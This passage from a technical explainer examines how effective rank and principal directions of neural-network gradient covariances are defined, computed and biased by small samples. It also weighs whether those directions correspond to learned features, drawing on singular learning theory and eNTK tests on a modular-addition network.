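The names are also confusing. The stable rank of a matrix is the sum of its squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. For G this is the trace of C over its largest eigenvalue, 1.25, but for C itself it is 4.25/4, or 1.06. *When do spectral gradient updates help in deep learning?* (Davis and Drusvyatskiy, 2025) uses a "nuclear rank", which is the participation ratio computed from singular values, and applies it to one layer's averaged gradient rather than to the covariance.

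The definitions can diverge widely on real data. In Del Giudice's main example, which uses the scores of 617,180 people on 30 personality traits, the entropy definition gives 17.5 dimensions, the participation ratio 10.8, and the trace divided by the largest eigenvalue 4.4. The sample is too large for sampling error to explain the gap. Del Giudice recommends the entropy definition for general use and the participation ratio as a cautious lower estimate, and considers the third too insensitive because it depends only on the largest eigenvalue's share of the trace.

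### Why a change in effective rank is hard to interpret

Effective rank ignores overall scale, so it would stay the same even if every gradient shrank by a factor of 1,000 and the outputs became almost insensitive to the parameters. The trace, which is the mean squared length of the gradients, measures that scale and takes almost no computation.

Effective rank can also fall when no direction has lost variance. If the gradients of examples 1 and 2 double in length, the covariance becomes diag(8, 0.5, 0). The variance along the second direction is still 0.5, but its share of the total drops from 20% to 6%, and the effective rank drops from 1.65 to 1.25. A falling effective rank during training may therefore mean that gradients no longer vary along some directions, or only that they vary more along one of them.

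Bathula and Joshi derive the exact condition. If T is the trace and r the effective rank, the rate at which r changes with the eigenvalue λₖ is

∂r/∂λₖ = −(r/T)(log pₖ + H).

This is positive only if log pₖ is less than −H, meaning the share pₖ is below 1/r. In the example, 1/r is 0.61. The first direction has a share of 0.8, so increasing its eigenvalue lowers the effective rank, at a rate of 0.18 per unit. The second has a share of 0.2, so increasing its eigenvalue raises the effective rank, at a rate of 0.73 per unit. Once its share exceeds 1/r, further increases lower the effective rank.

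The entropy definition is very sensitive to weak new directions because the logarithm of a share goes to minus infinity as the share approaches zero. Suppose two equal directions hold 90% of the variance and 1,000 equally weak ones hold the remaining 10%. The entropy effective rank is about 5.2, which is close to neither the number of strong directions (2) nor the total (1,002). The participation ratio is 2.5, because squaring the shares almost eliminates the contribution of the weak directions. That makes it the better summary if the weak directions are noise, but if they are rare features, the ratio barely reflects them.

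The same derivative gives an estimate of how much each example contributes to the effective rank. Bathula and Joshi remove an example, recompute the mean and measure the change in effective rank. To first order, the contribution is the sum of the example's squared components along the principal directions, weighted by the derivatives. The approximation requires the example's gradient to be small relative to the gaps between eigenvalues. The calculation is useful because a few unusual examples can account for much of the effective rank.

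Even a stable and accurate effective rank can differ from the number of underlying variables. Del Giudice distinguishes it from intrinsic dimensionality, the smallest number of variables needed to describe the important structure in the data. Effective rank can be higher than intrinsic dimensionality. Suppose each example has an angle φ and its gradient is (cos φ, sin φ), with the angles spread evenly around a circle. The examples differ in a single variable, but the covariance is diag(0.5, 0.5), so the effective rank is 2. Effective rank can also be too low to count the underlying variables. Two features that usually occur together produce correlated gradients, so the effective rank is below 2 even if the network computes each feature separately.

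### Power-law spectra

In many networks, no clear gap separates large eigenvalues from small ones, which makes it harder to count directions. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Overlooked Structure of Stochastic Gradients*, computed the gradient covariance of small image classifiers while holding the parameters fixed. Apart from a few large outliers, the eigenvalues roughly followed a power law, with the kth eigenvalue proportional to k⁻ˢ. A goodness-of-fit test did not reject this form for any of the six combinations of network, dataset and training state in their main comparison. The exponent s ranged from 0.86 to 1.43.

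Half of those networks had random weights, and their power-law exponents were close to those of the trained ones. For a fully connected network on handwritten digits, the exponent was 0.864 before training and 0.866 after, so a power law is not evidence that a network has learned anything. Xie and colleagues did not test large transformers, the type of network behind current language models.

A power law has no natural cut-off, since each eigenvalue is only slightly smaller than the one before. The table shows the approximate effective rank under each definition when s = 1, for spectra of two lengths.

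| Definition | 1,000 eigenvalues | 10,000 eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 180 | 740 |
| Participation ratio | 34 | 58 |
| Trace over largest | 7.5 | 9.8 |
| Components for 80% of the variance | 224 | 1,412 |
| Components for 90% of the variance | 473 | 3,758 |

The longer spectrum has the same shape and the same leading eigenvalues, but its entropy effective rank is four times as high. As the spectrum gets longer, the entropy effective rank grows without limit if s is 1 or less, and slowly approaches a limit if s is greater than 1. With s = 1.3, it is about 43 for 1,000 eigenvalues and about 70 for 10,000, and its limit is about 151.

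Ranks counted with an absolute cut-off also vary with the cut-off chosen. *GRADE* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses gradients to predict whether a language model can answer a question correctly. It takes the gradient of one weight matrix for a single question, projects it onto the space spanned by the layer's activations and counts the singular values above a cut-off. In one of the paper's examples, a cut-off of 10⁻⁴ gives a rank of 269 and a cut-off of 10⁻⁵ gives 299. Multiplying the gradient by a constant would also change these counts.

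Wang and colleagues switch to the stable rank for this reason. It needs no cut-off, but it depends mainly on the largest eigenvalue and very little on the tail. One version of their method calculates it by dividing the sum of the singular values by the largest, and the other squares the values first (its denominator appears to contain a misprint). For eigenvalues 2 and 0.5, these formulas give 1.25 and 1.06.

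Another option is to report the slope of the spectrum instead of a count. Liu and colleagues do this for activation spectra by fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the eigenvalues over a range of ranks fixed in advance. They use ranks 100 to 200 for 12-layer models, 200 to 400 for 36 layers and 400 to 800 for 48 layers, on the grounds that larger models have learned more directions. The slope needs no cut-off, but it depends on the chosen range. It also depends on whether the spectrum is of eigenvalues or singular values, because the slope for singular values is half the slope for eigenvalues.

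### Computing the spectrum

For a probe set of up to a few thousand examples, the easiest method uses the matrix of inner products, GGᵀ (the Gram matrix).

1. Choose one number per example, such as the loss or the logit of a particular class, and compute its gradient by backpropagation.
2. Compute the inner product of every pair of gradients. If G does not fit in memory, load two blocks of rows at a time.
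3. To centre the gradients, subtract the row mean and the column mean from each entry and add back the overall mean.
4. Find the eigenvalues of the resulting N × N matrix, divide them by N and compute the effective rank.
5. If the principal directions are needed, multiply each eigenvector by Gᵀ and rescale the result to unit length. (For centred directions, subtract the mean gradient from the rows of G first.)

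With 1,000 examples and 100 million parameters, G holds 10¹¹ numbers for a single output, which take up 400 GB at four bytes each. The Gram matrix has only a million entries and takes up 4 MB. Lin's estimate of 40,000 GB is a hundred times larger because it covers 100 output classes. A Gram matrix over all example-class pairs would have 100,000 rows and take up 40 GB, which is possible to store but slow to decompose.

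For larger problems, Lin finds the leading eigenvectors of K = GGᵀ by Lanczos iteration, which needs only the product of K with a given vector w. The first stage of that product computes Gᵀw, the gradient of the sum of the outputs weighted by the entries of w. Backpropagation gives this directly. The second stage multiplies the result by G, which gives the rate at which each output changes when the parameters move in that direction. Forward-mode differentiation computes these rates without computing individual gradients. Both stages can run over small batches of examples.

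Lanczos iteration starts from a random vector. At each step it multiplies the latest vector by K, removes any component along the earlier vectors and rescales what is left. After m steps, projecting K onto these vectors gives an m × m matrix whose largest eigenvalues approximate those of K. Lin takes 2k steps to find the top k eigenvectors, so finding 50 requires 100 multiplications by K.

Language models have one output per vocabulary item, which makes even the vectors very long. But the outputs are a linear function of the final hidden layer, so Lin works with the gradients of that layer and uses a small matrix to account for the last linear step. This method gives exactly the same non-zero eigenvalues, and the eigenvectors are easy to convert back.

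The leading eigenvalues are not enough to compute an effective rank. For the power law with s = 1 and 1,000 eigenvalues, the top 100 hold 69% of the variance. If a researcher rescales those 100 to sum to one and ignores the rest, the entropy effective rank is 40 instead of 180. The researcher can find how much variance is missing from the trace, which equals the mean squared gradient length and can be computed without eigenvalues. The participation ratio requires no eigendecomposition, because it is the squared trace of the Gram matrix divided by the sum of that matrix's squared entries.

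A third method, random projection, multiplies each gradient by a random matrix with far fewer rows than the network has parameters, scaled so that inner products are correct on average. With 4,096 rows, 1,000 projected gradients take up 16 MB instead of 400 GB. The typical error in an inner product is about 1/√4,096, or 1.6%, of the product of the two gradients' lengths. These errors have little effect on the leading eigenvalues, but they accumulate across the many small ones and make those estimates unreliable.

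### Too few examples

A gradient covariance computed from N examples has at most N non-zero eigenvalues, or N − 1 after centring, however many parameters the network has. Its effective rank has the same upper limit, so using few examples makes any network's gradients look low-dimensional.

Suppose the gradients have 4,096 dimensions and the same variance in every direction. The true effective rank is 4,096, and any 128 directions hold 3.1% of the variance. With 200 examples, the sample covariance has only 200 non-zero eigenvalues, so the largest 128 must hold at least 128/200, or 64%, of the sample variance. Random-matrix theory predicts about 72%. A researcher could mistake this for strong concentration, even though the gradients have no preferred direction. Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, used 200 examples for the largest language models and 2,000 for the others,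 and notes that the leading 128-dimensional subspace was not stable at the smaller sample size.

According to Del Giudice, sampling error spreads the eigenvalues out, so the large ones are too large, the small ones are too small, and the estimated effective rank is usually too low. The bias depends on the sample size, so comparisons between groups of different sizes are unreliable.

Something similar happens when the rows are the tokens of a single text. For questions that a model could not answer, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.36 between the stable rank of the gradient and input length. Dividing it by the stable rank of the activations, which also grows with length, reduced the correlation to 0.18.

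#### Random-matrix baselines

One safeguard is to compare the spectrum with that of pure noise. As *Stochastic Optimization Under Power-Law Spectra* (2026) notes, the eigenvalues of isotropic Gaussian data in many dimensions follow the Marchenko–Pastur law. For N examples in P dimensions, each with variance 1, the non-zero sample eigenvalues lie approximately between (1 − √(P/N))² and (1 + √(P/N))². For 200 examples in 4,096 dimensions, this range is 12.4 to 30.5, although every true eigenvalue is 1.

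The theory also predicts that a real direction produces a visible outlier in the spectrum only if its true variance exceeds 1 + √(P/N) times the background. This threshold is 5.5 times the background with 200 examples and 2.4 times with 2,000.

Kritchman and Nadler (2008) turned this kind of theory into a procedure for counting components. It tests eigenvalues one at a time, starting with the largest, to determine whether each is too large to come from noise. For gradients, the noise model is hard to choose. If the true spectrum is a power law, most of its leading eigenvalues will exceed an isotropic baseline, and the test will give a large count without identifying a boundary between the counted components and the rest. Rejecting isotropic noise shows that the gradients have some structure, but it doesn't establish how many features they contain.

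#### Corrected estimators

Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, derived a simple approximation for the bias of the participation ratio. If a data matrix has N rows and Q columns, both sampled at random from a much larger matrix, then on average

1/(measured value) ≈ 1/N + 1/Q + 1/(true value).

The approximation assumes that the rows have similar lengths, that the columns do too, and that all three quantities on the right are large. If every parameter is included, the term with Q disappears, and a true participation ratio of 100 is estimated as about 67 from 200 examples and about 95 from 2,000. A random projection to Q dimensions restores that term, so with 1,000 examples and Q = 4,096, a true ratio of 200 would be estimated as about 160.

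The bias arises because the denominator of the participation ratio averages the squared inner products over all pairs of gradients, including each gradient paired with itself, and these self-pairs give much larger values than the others. Chun and colleagues remove the bias by averaging only over distinct examples.

The isotropic case shows how well this can work. Each gradient has a squared length of about 4,096, while two different gradients have an inner product of about 64 in typical size. The usual formula gives a participation ratio of 191 for 200 examples. Leaving out the self-pairs gives 4,096²/64², which is 4,096, the correct answer. (This is the uncentred version. Centring adds further terms that need the same treatment.)

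Chun and colleagues tested their estimator on activations from the language model Llama 3, using 483 sentences in each of nine languages. As they reduced the number of sentences, their estimate changed little, while the uncorrected estimate fell. With a tenth of the sentences, the uncorrected values were much too low in every layer but still followed roughly the same pattern from layer to layer. Comparisons at equal sample size may therefore be informative even when the absolute values are wrong. Chun and colleagues did not test gradients, but their derivation applies to any matrix whose rows and columns are random samples.

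The entropy definition has no equally simple correction. Del Giudice recommends shrinkage methods, which pull the extreme eigenvalues towards the middle before the entropy is computed. One of these methods works well when there are about as many variables as observations, or somewhat more. With network gradients, there can be a million times more parameters (variables) than examples (observations), which is far outside that range.

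Another common check is to compute the effective rank on larger and larger subsets and see whether it levels off. On a power-law spectrum, it may not level off at any practical sample size. The curve is still useful, because a value that keeps rising with sample size mainly reflects how many samples were used.

#### Split-half checks

To check whether the directions themselves are reproducible, a researcher can split the probe set in half and compute the principal directions of each half. A demanding test is to measure how much of one half's variance the leading directions from the other half explain. In the isotropic case, 128 directions explain about 72% of the variance in the 200 examples used to find them, but only about 3% in new examples.

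The researcher can also compare the two sets of directions. Let G₁ and G₂ hold the gradients of the two halves, and let u₁ and u₂ be eigenvectors of their Gram matrices with eigenvalues λ₁ and λ₂. The cosine between the corresponding parameter directions is u₁ᵀG₁G₂ᵀu₂/√(λ₁λ₂). This needs only the inner products between the halves, so the researcher never has to store a vector with one entry per parameter. Each half must also have enough examples to determine the directions being compared, since 100 examples cannot determine 128 directions.

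### Unstable eigenvectors and stable subspaces

Principal directions can fail such a check individually but pass it as a group. Suppose three directions have true variances of 2, 1.98 and 0.1, and sampling error adds a covariance of 0.02 between the first two. This error turns the leading eigenvector by about 32 degrees. The same error between the first and third directions would turn it by only 0.6 degrees. The plane of the first two directions is therefore stable, but the eigenvectors within it are close to arbitrary. If their eigenvalues were equal, as in the earlier example of a tie, they would be completely arbitrary.

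Xie and colleagues apply the Davis–Kahan theorem to gradient covariances. Under this theorem, the sine of the angle between a true eigenvector and its estimate is at most twice the size of the error in the matrix, divided by the gap to the nearest neighbouring eigenvalue. On a power-law spectrum, the gaps shrink faster than the eigenvalues. With s = 1, the gap after the first eigenvalue is half the first eigenvalue, but the gap after the tenth is only 1/110 of it, and after the hundredth 1/10,100. The theorem therefore guarantees very little about eigenvectors beyond the first few, but it does not prove that they are unstable, because it gives only an upper limit on the angle.

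The error can be calculated more precisely for Gaussian gradients. For a spectrum of 1,000 eigenvalues with s = 1 and a probe set of 1,000 examples, a first-order approximation gives a typical error of about 5 degrees for the first eigenvector and 35 degrees for the tenth. The span of the first ten is estimated much more accurately, with a squared overlap of about 94% between the true and estimated spans, where 100% means they are identical. A claim about what the first ten directions jointly contain could therefore be sound even if a description of the tenth alone would change with the next sample.

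## The argument that principal directions are a network's features

Even when the leading directions are stable, PCA alone gives no reason to expect them to match anything a network has learned. McDougall and colleagues proposed one while studying basin breadth, which is how far the parameters can move from a minimum before the loss rises noticeably. Some researchers suspect that training finds broad basins more easily and that networks in them generalise better. McDougall and colleagues argued that a basin's breadth depends on how many independent features the network has and how large they are.

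### From curvature to features

The argument has four steps.

1. Suppose the network fits every training example perfectly. The loss is then at a minimum, and a small parameter step δ raises it by about ½δᵀHδ, where H is the Hessian.
2. At a perfect fit, the Hessian reduces to the Gauss-Newton matrix. For squared error, its (i, j) entry is the average over examples of ∂f/∂θᵢ × ∂f/∂θⱼ.
3. Each derivative ∂f/∂θᵢ is a function of the input, and the post calls this function a feature. Every entry of H is then an inner product of two features over the dataset, which is zero if the features are orthogonal.
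4. Each eigenvector of H therefore defines a combination of features that is orthogonal to all the other combinations, and its eigenvalue is the mean square of that combination. A zero eigenvalue means that the network has fewer independent features than parameters, and the loss is flat in that direction, at least to second order.

The post illustrates this with the model f(x) = θ₀ + θ₁x + θ₂cos x, whose derivatives are 1, x and cos x. It leaves the averages as symbols, but if the inputs are spread evenly between −π and π, every off-diagonal average is zero and the diagonal entries are 1, π²/3 (about 3.29) and 0.5. The eigenvectors are then the three parameter axes, so the principal components are 1, x and cos x. The basin's width along an eigenvector is proportional to 1/√λ, so the basin is about 2.6 times as wide along θ₂ as along θ₁.

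If the dataset contains only the inputs −1 and 1, one eigenvalue is zero. The cosine is 0.54 at both inputs, so on this dataset it is a multiple of the constant. Raising θ₂ by 1 and lowering θ₀ by 0.54 changes neither output.

In a deep network, features from earlier layers enter the gradient multiplied by the derivatives of later activation functions. McDougall and colleagues therefore proposed working one layer at a time, finding orthogonal combinations of each layer's activations and rewriting the weights in terms of them. They hoped each combination would have one understandable meaning, unlike single neurons, which often respond to several unrelated things.

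### Information loss

*Information Loss --> Basin flatness* (Hebbar, 2022) makes a related argument that starts from the training examples. In a network with one output, N parameters and k training examples, where N is larger than k, holding the output fixed on one example removes one direction in which the parameters can move freely. The parameter settings that give the same outputs on all k examples therefore usually form a surface of N − k dimensions. Hebbar shows that the surface can have more dimensions only if the k output gradients are linearly dependent.

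According to Hebbar, such dependence usually arises because the network discards information. Suppose several inputs produce identical activations at some layer. Their gradients then agree for every later parameter and can differ only for earlier ones. With 50 such inputs and 10 earlier parameters, the gradients span at most 11 dimensions. On this account, a low rank means the network no longer distinguishes some of its inputs, which is close to the usual interpretation of effective rank.

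Commenting on Hebbar's post, Spencer Becker-Kahn pointed out that although information loss implies low rank, the reverse may not hold. Hebbar agreed that low rank strongly suggests information loss but does not prove it. For example, a linear model with weights 1 and 2 gives outputs 1, 2 and 3 for the inputs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The third gradient is the sum of the first two, so the gradients are linearly dependent, but the model still distinguishes all three inputs.

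Hebbar's early experiments also gave little support to the idea that training favours these solutions. In networks with about 20 parameters and 4 examples, the dimension of the surface poorly predicted which solution training would find.

### Perfect fit and a simple loss

Few networks used in practice meet the condition in the first step. With softmax and cross-entropy, a perfect fit requires infinite logits, and the error term does not necessarily shrink faster than the Gauss-Newton part. Hebbar acknowledges this case and sets it aside.

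Reaching a minimum is not enough either. Suppose a network has one parameter, θ, and its output is θ², which cannot reach the label of −1. The loss ½(θ² + 1)² is lowest at θ = 0, where its second derivative is 2 but the output gradient is zero. All the curvature there comes from the error term, and none comes from anything that counts as a feature under the third step.

*Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) avoids the need for a perfect fit by changing the loss. Its "behavioural loss" is the average squared difference between the network's outputs at new parameters and at the trained ones. This loss is zero at the trained parameters whatever the labels are, and its Hessian there is exactly twice the uncentred output-gradient covariance. It also distinguishes networks with the same average training loss that compute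 different functions. However, training does not use this loss, so the breadth of its basin is no longer direct evidence about which solutions training finds.

The loss must also be simple. In a comment on McDougall and colleagues' post, Becker-Kahn noted that it treats the second derivative of the loss with respect to the output as a single number. With several outputs, that derivative is a matrix between the output gradients. Bushnaq replied that a diagonal matrix would only give some outputs more weight than others, and asked whether any loss used in practice has off-diagonal terms. Becker-Kahn then accepted that the point mattered less than it had first seemed.

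Softmax cross-entropy has off-diagonal terms when the outputs are logits, because its matrix is diag(p) − ppᵀ. These terms matter for a parameter that raises every logit equally. Such a parameter has a large output gradient but doesn't affect the probabilities, so it can dominate the output-gradient covariance even though its eigenvalue in the Fisher matrix is zero. Hebbar solves this by treating the probabilities as the outputs.

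### Whether a gradient entry is a feature

Becker-Kahn's more basic objection was that the third step is a definition. The post appears to define a feature as an entry of the matrix of output derivatives. Its example is linear in the parameters, which multiply the functions 1, x and cos x, so differentiating with respect to the parameters must return those functions.

Bushnaq answered that a feature, as interpretability researchers usually use the word, is a function from the input to the activation of a neuron or a combination of neurons. For very small parameter changes, the gradient describes the network as if it were one large linear layer. If many layers together approximate cos x for the final layer to use, cos x will appear in the gradient. McDougall added in the same discussion that a feature should also represent an important and meaningful concept, but nothing in the derivation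 ensures this. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three working definitions of a feature and were not confident in any of them.

Bushnaq's answer is exactly right for the last layer, where the derivative for each weight is the activation entering it. For earlier weights, that activation is multiplied by the sensitivity of everything downstream, and the product may not resemble any activation. Suppose the output is tanh(wx) with w = 3. The inputs 2 and −2 give outputs very close to 1 and −1, but the derivatives with respect to w are only about ±0.00005 because tanh is saturated. The network clearly separates these two inputs, yet their gradient covariance is almost zero. The forum post *Why I stopped being into basin broadness* describes the same problem in attention layers, where no gradient passes through a saturated softmax, although someone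 interpreting the network would often still want to count what the layer does.

Counting eigenvalues can also overcount features, because every gradient combines activations with sensitivities. Bushnaq and colleagues show that, in a fully connected layer, each linear dependence among the activations creates as many zero eigenvalues as the next layer has neurons. By the same reasoning, if the activations span 10 dimensions and the sensitivities span 5, the gradients can span up to 50. If activations and sensitivities are also statistically independent, which the paper assumes as an approximation, the layer's effective rank is the product of their two effective ranks. A layer with 10 equally strong features could then have an effective rank of 50.

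Becker-Kahn also doubted that such arguments could reveal much about deep learning, because they rely only on standard facts about smooth functions. A network with random weights also has orthogonal principal directions, so their existence is not evidence of learning. Bushnaq did not claim that it was, and called the argument "just a suggestive hint" that orthogonality might be the right way to define independent features.

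### Orthogonality and mixing

The eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix can always be chosen to be perpendicular, whether or not the network's features are. Suppose a network scores photographs with the output θ₁a + θ₂b, where a is 1 if the photograph contains a car and −1 if it does not, and b is defined the same way for a road. Cars and roads each appear in half of the photographs, and a and b agree in 80% of them. The gradient with respect to (θ₁, θ₂) is (a, b), and its covariance matrix has 1 on the diagonal and 0.6 elsewhere.

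The eigenvectors are (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, with eigenvalues 1.6 and 0.4. The first component separates photographs with both a car and a road from those with neither. The second separates cars without roads from roads without cars. Both components mix the car and road features, although the network has a separate parameter for each. A weaker correlation does not reduce the mixing, because the eigenvectors would be the same if a and b agreed in only 51% of the photographs. The mixing is milder when one feature is much stronger. If a took the values 2 and −2, the leading component would weight the two parameters by 0.94 and 0.33.

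The cosine model behaves the same way. If its inputs lie between −1 and 1, the constant and the cosine overlap strongly, and the leading component becomes 0.76 + 0.65 cos x, although the model is unchanged.

Bushnaq and colleagues tested a version of the layer-by-layer proposal with the Local Interaction Basis, which they build from layer-to-layer gradients. In small image classifiers, PCA of activations spread the distinction between animals and vehicles over several components, while this basis concentrated it in one component per layer. Setting that component to its average value for the correct category raised accuracy from 47.6% to 54.6%, which is good evidence that the component carries the distinction.

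The method did less well elsewhere. In five networks trained to add numbers modulo 113 (keeping the remainder after division by 113), it was not consistently better than PCA at isolating single frequencies, the natural features of that task. In GPT-2 small, the first four directions tracked a token's position in the text, but most of the others examined had no clear meaning. PCA gave similar results there. Because the method uses gradients with respect to activations, these results are only indirect evidence about parameter gradients. They do show that orthogonal, sensitivity-based directions are not necessarily interpretable.

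#### Equal eigenvalues

When eigenvalues are equal, as in the earlier example of a tie, the eigenvectors are arbitrary, so orthogonality does not even determine how they mix the features. The effective rank can still count the features correctly. For example, a model could have ten parameters, one for each of ten equally common words, and output the parameter for the word it receives. Its effective rank is 10, but any ten perpendicular directions are valid eigenvectors.

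Symmetric tasks tend to produce such ties. A network that adds numbers modulo 113 can represent each number by the sine and cosine of an angle. These two functions have equal variance over all 113 numbers, so if the network gives them equal weight, any pair of waves a quarter-cycle apart serves equally well as axes. The natural thing to interpret is therefore the plane the waves span, since the axes within it are not well defined.

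#### More features than dimensions

A space with n dimensions has room for at most n perpendicular directions. Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to compress five features into two numbers and then reconstruct them. When the features were usually active, the network stored the two most important ones in perpendicular directions, much as PCA would. When the features were rarely active, it also stored others in directions that were not perpendicular, which caused some interference between features. Elhage and colleagues call this superposition.

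If gradients pointed equally often along five evenly spaced directions in a plane, their covariance would have two equal eigenvalues. The effective rank would be 2 instead of 5, and any two perpendicular directions in the plane could serve as the eigenvectors. Principal directions can't outnumber dimensions, though this limit is looser for parameters than for activations because a network has far more parameters. A possible remedy is to allow more directions than dimensions and require that only a few are active on each input, as in the decomposition method of *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025).

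### The objection from singular learning theory

Singular learning theory studies statistical models, including neural networks, in which many parameter settings compute the same function. It gives reason to doubt that the Hessian measures how broad a basin is. A comment on *Why I stopped being into basin broadness* uses losses of the form w²ᵏ as an example, with a single parameter w and a minimum at zero.

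| Loss | Second derivative at w = 0 | Width of the region with loss below 10⁻⁶ | Learning coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 2 | 0.002 | 1/2 |
| w⁴ | 0 | 0.063 | 1/4 |
| w⁶ | 0 | 0.2 | 1/6 |

At w = 0, the second derivative is zero for both w⁴ and w⁶, although the basin of w⁶ is about three times as wide at this loss. Up to a factor of ½, these are the squared-error losses for outputs w² and w³ with a target of zero. Both outputs have zero gradient at w = 0, so the gradient covariance does not distinguish the two basins either.

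The learning coefficient λ describes how fast a basin shrinks as the loss tolerance ε decreases. For small ε, the volume of parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum is roughly proportional to ε^λ, apart from a possible logarithmic factor. Making ε a million times smaller shrinks this volume by a factor of 1,000 when the loss is w², 32 when it is w⁴ and 10 when it is w⁶. The local learning coefficient applies the same definition to the neighbourhood of a particular minimum. A low value means that many nearby settings do almost equally well.

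If the loss rises quadratically in r directions and is completely flat in the rest, λ is r/2. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) shows that λ is also half the rank of the output derivatives wherever that rank is constant nearby. In such cases, the coefficient and the number of non-zero eigenvalues can each be calculated from the other.

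The Hessian's rank and the effective parameter count, defined as 2λ, can differ when flat directions interact. With the loss w₁²w₂², changing either parameter alone from zero leaves the loss unchanged, but changing both raises it. The Hessian at zero is the zero matrix, and its rank of zero would suggest that no parameter matters. Bushnaq and colleagues calculate an effective parameter count of one.

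#### What the coefficient leaves out

The local learning coefficient is a single number for each minimum, so it has no eigenvectors that could serve as candidate features. Its exact value is also hard to obtain. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) cites exact results for deep linear networks and a few other models, but derives only an upper bound for three-layer networks. In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, Lakkapragada (2025) estimated how the coefficient grows with problem difficulty in several families of small models. Some of the estimates followed known laws, and others deviated from theory.

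In the limit of small ε, the coefficient does not depend on the size of the non-zero eigenvalues, but any measurement has a finite resolution. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues give the example of the loss c²w² + w⁴ with a small c. If c = 0.1, the two terms are equal at w = 0.1, where each is 0.0001. At losses well above this, the measured coefficient is about 1/4, and at losses well below it, about 1/2. They suggest choosing the resolution to suit the question, and say that how to choose a cut-off in general is an open problem.

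The standard estimator draws parameter settings near the trained ones, favours those with low loss, and averages the rise in loss. For a quadratic loss, Ji and colleagues give the result as

½ Σ sμₖ/(1 + sμₖ),

where the μₖ are the eigenvalues of the Fisher matrix and s sets the resolution. Each eigenvalue much larger than 1/s adds about one half. With eigenvalues 2, 0.5 and 0, twice the estimate is 1.0 at s = 1 and 1.98 at s = 100, while the effective rank is 1.65 at any scale. Twice the estimate is thus a count of directions with an explicit cut-off.

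#### Looking for structure with the coefficient

Recent work in this tradition looks for structure by comparing many measurements. Some researchers track the coefficient during training, where it marks stages of learning in small transformers, or measure it for only one component or one kind of data. Others measure susceptibilities, which describe how a small change in the data affects a component's behaviour, averaged over nearby parameter settings. *Patterning* (2026) uses susceptibilities to connect training data with internal structure. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) explains how researchers can apply a theory of Bayesian learning to ordinary training by treating the neighbourhood of the current parameters as its own Bayesian model.

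Ji and colleagues compared such measurements with a mechanism they had identified independently. They studied how Pythia-1B, a language model with saved copies from 154 points in training, closes nested brackets. Using interventions alone, they assigned 26 of the model's 144 components to a circuit for this task. They then compared the geometry of each component with the effect of removing it.

Changes in a component's Fisher trace had a median correlation of 0.51 with changes in the effect of removing it. But pairing each trace with the typical removal effect across the model gave 0.50, so much of the association reflects a trend that all components share. The resolution-dependent count was more specific to its component, correlating at 0.40 with the component's own removal effect and at 0.13 with the typical one. Within the circuit, however, its correlation with the component's own effect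 was only 0.09. Ji and colleagues explain that these components grew more influential along directions that already mattered, which increases the trace but not the count. The spectrum also had no gap, so the count kept rising as the resolution increased.

These measurements also show how much the w⁴ objection matters in practice. For changes small enough to preserve the model's predictions, the correction beyond the quadratic part was typically 0.03% of the estimate at a moderate resolution. The Fisher spectrum therefore accounted for nearly all of the estimate, although flat directions could contribute more at a finer resolution. Standard sampling methods moved each weight by several times its typical size, far outside this region. The evidence comes from one model and mainly artificial bracket strings. For the fully trained model, the correlation across components between the estimated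 coefficient and the effect of removal fell from 0.64 to 0.16 on brackets in natural text.

### Independent changes in the outputs

One part of the 2022 argument does not depend on the disputed premises. The number of non-zero eigenvalues of the uncentred output-gradient covariance equals the number of independent patterns of output change that small parameter steps can produce across the probe set. Each eigenvector of the corresponding kernel is one such pattern. Producing that pattern at unit size requires a parameter step of length 1/√λ, where λ is the eigenvector's kernel eigenvalue.

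In the earlier example with four gradients, the kernel's eigenvalues are 8 and 2, so moving the outputs on examples 3 and 4 apart takes a step twice as long as moving those on examples 1 and 2 apart by the same amount. No small step raises the outputs on examples 1 and 2 together. These facts hold for any differentiable network, whether or not it fits its data, and they do not depend on which eigenvectors we choose when eigenvalues are tied.

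They are also local, and large changes can have different effects. In Pythia-1B, the eight attention heads in the first layer do overlapping work, and removing all eight has a far greater effect than the sum of the effects of removing each one alone. Changes in the sum of their Fisher traces had a correlation of 0.71 with changes in the sum of the individual effects, but only 0.03 with changes in the effect of removing all eight.

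## Tests against features that are known or labelled

Any network has principal directions, and each describes an independent change in its outputs. Testing whether those changes correspond to features requires a network whose features are already known, or labelled examples. Lin ran the most direct tests of this kind, using the eigenvectors of the eNTK, which give every example a score.

### Addition modulo 29

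The first network adds two numbers, a and b, and keeps the remainder after division by 29. Its input has 29 slots for a and 29 for b, with a 1 in the slot for each number and 0 everywhere else. It has one layer of 512 hidden units, which square their inputs, and 29 outputs that score the possible answers. Lin trained it on 70% of the 841 pairs. It soon fitted all the training pairs, but its accuracy on the rest stayed at zero until about the 90th pass through the data and then jumped to 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

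Earlier work by Andrey Gromov gives a formula for the weights that such a network learns. Each hidden unit computes cos A + cos B, where the angles A and B are proportional to a and b respectively, and both waves have the same frequency. Squaring this sum produces the term 2 cos A cos B, which equals cos(A + B) + cos(A − B), so the hidden layer contains waves in a + b and in a − b. The output weights for each candidate answer q are also waves, with phases chosen so that only the terms in a + b − q remain after summing over the hidden units. The cosines for the 28 non-zero frequencies add up to 28 at the correct answer and to −1 at every other answer.

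After training, the eNTK spectrum has two sharp drops, which Lin calls cliffs. Each cliff comes after a group of 56 eigenvalues. With 29 possible values for a and b, there are 14 distinct frequencies, each with a sine and a cosine. This gives 28 waves in a and 28 in b, or 56 in all. There are also 56 waves in a + b and a − b. Lin matched the first group of eigenvectors to the waves in a and b, and the second to the waves in a + b and a − b.

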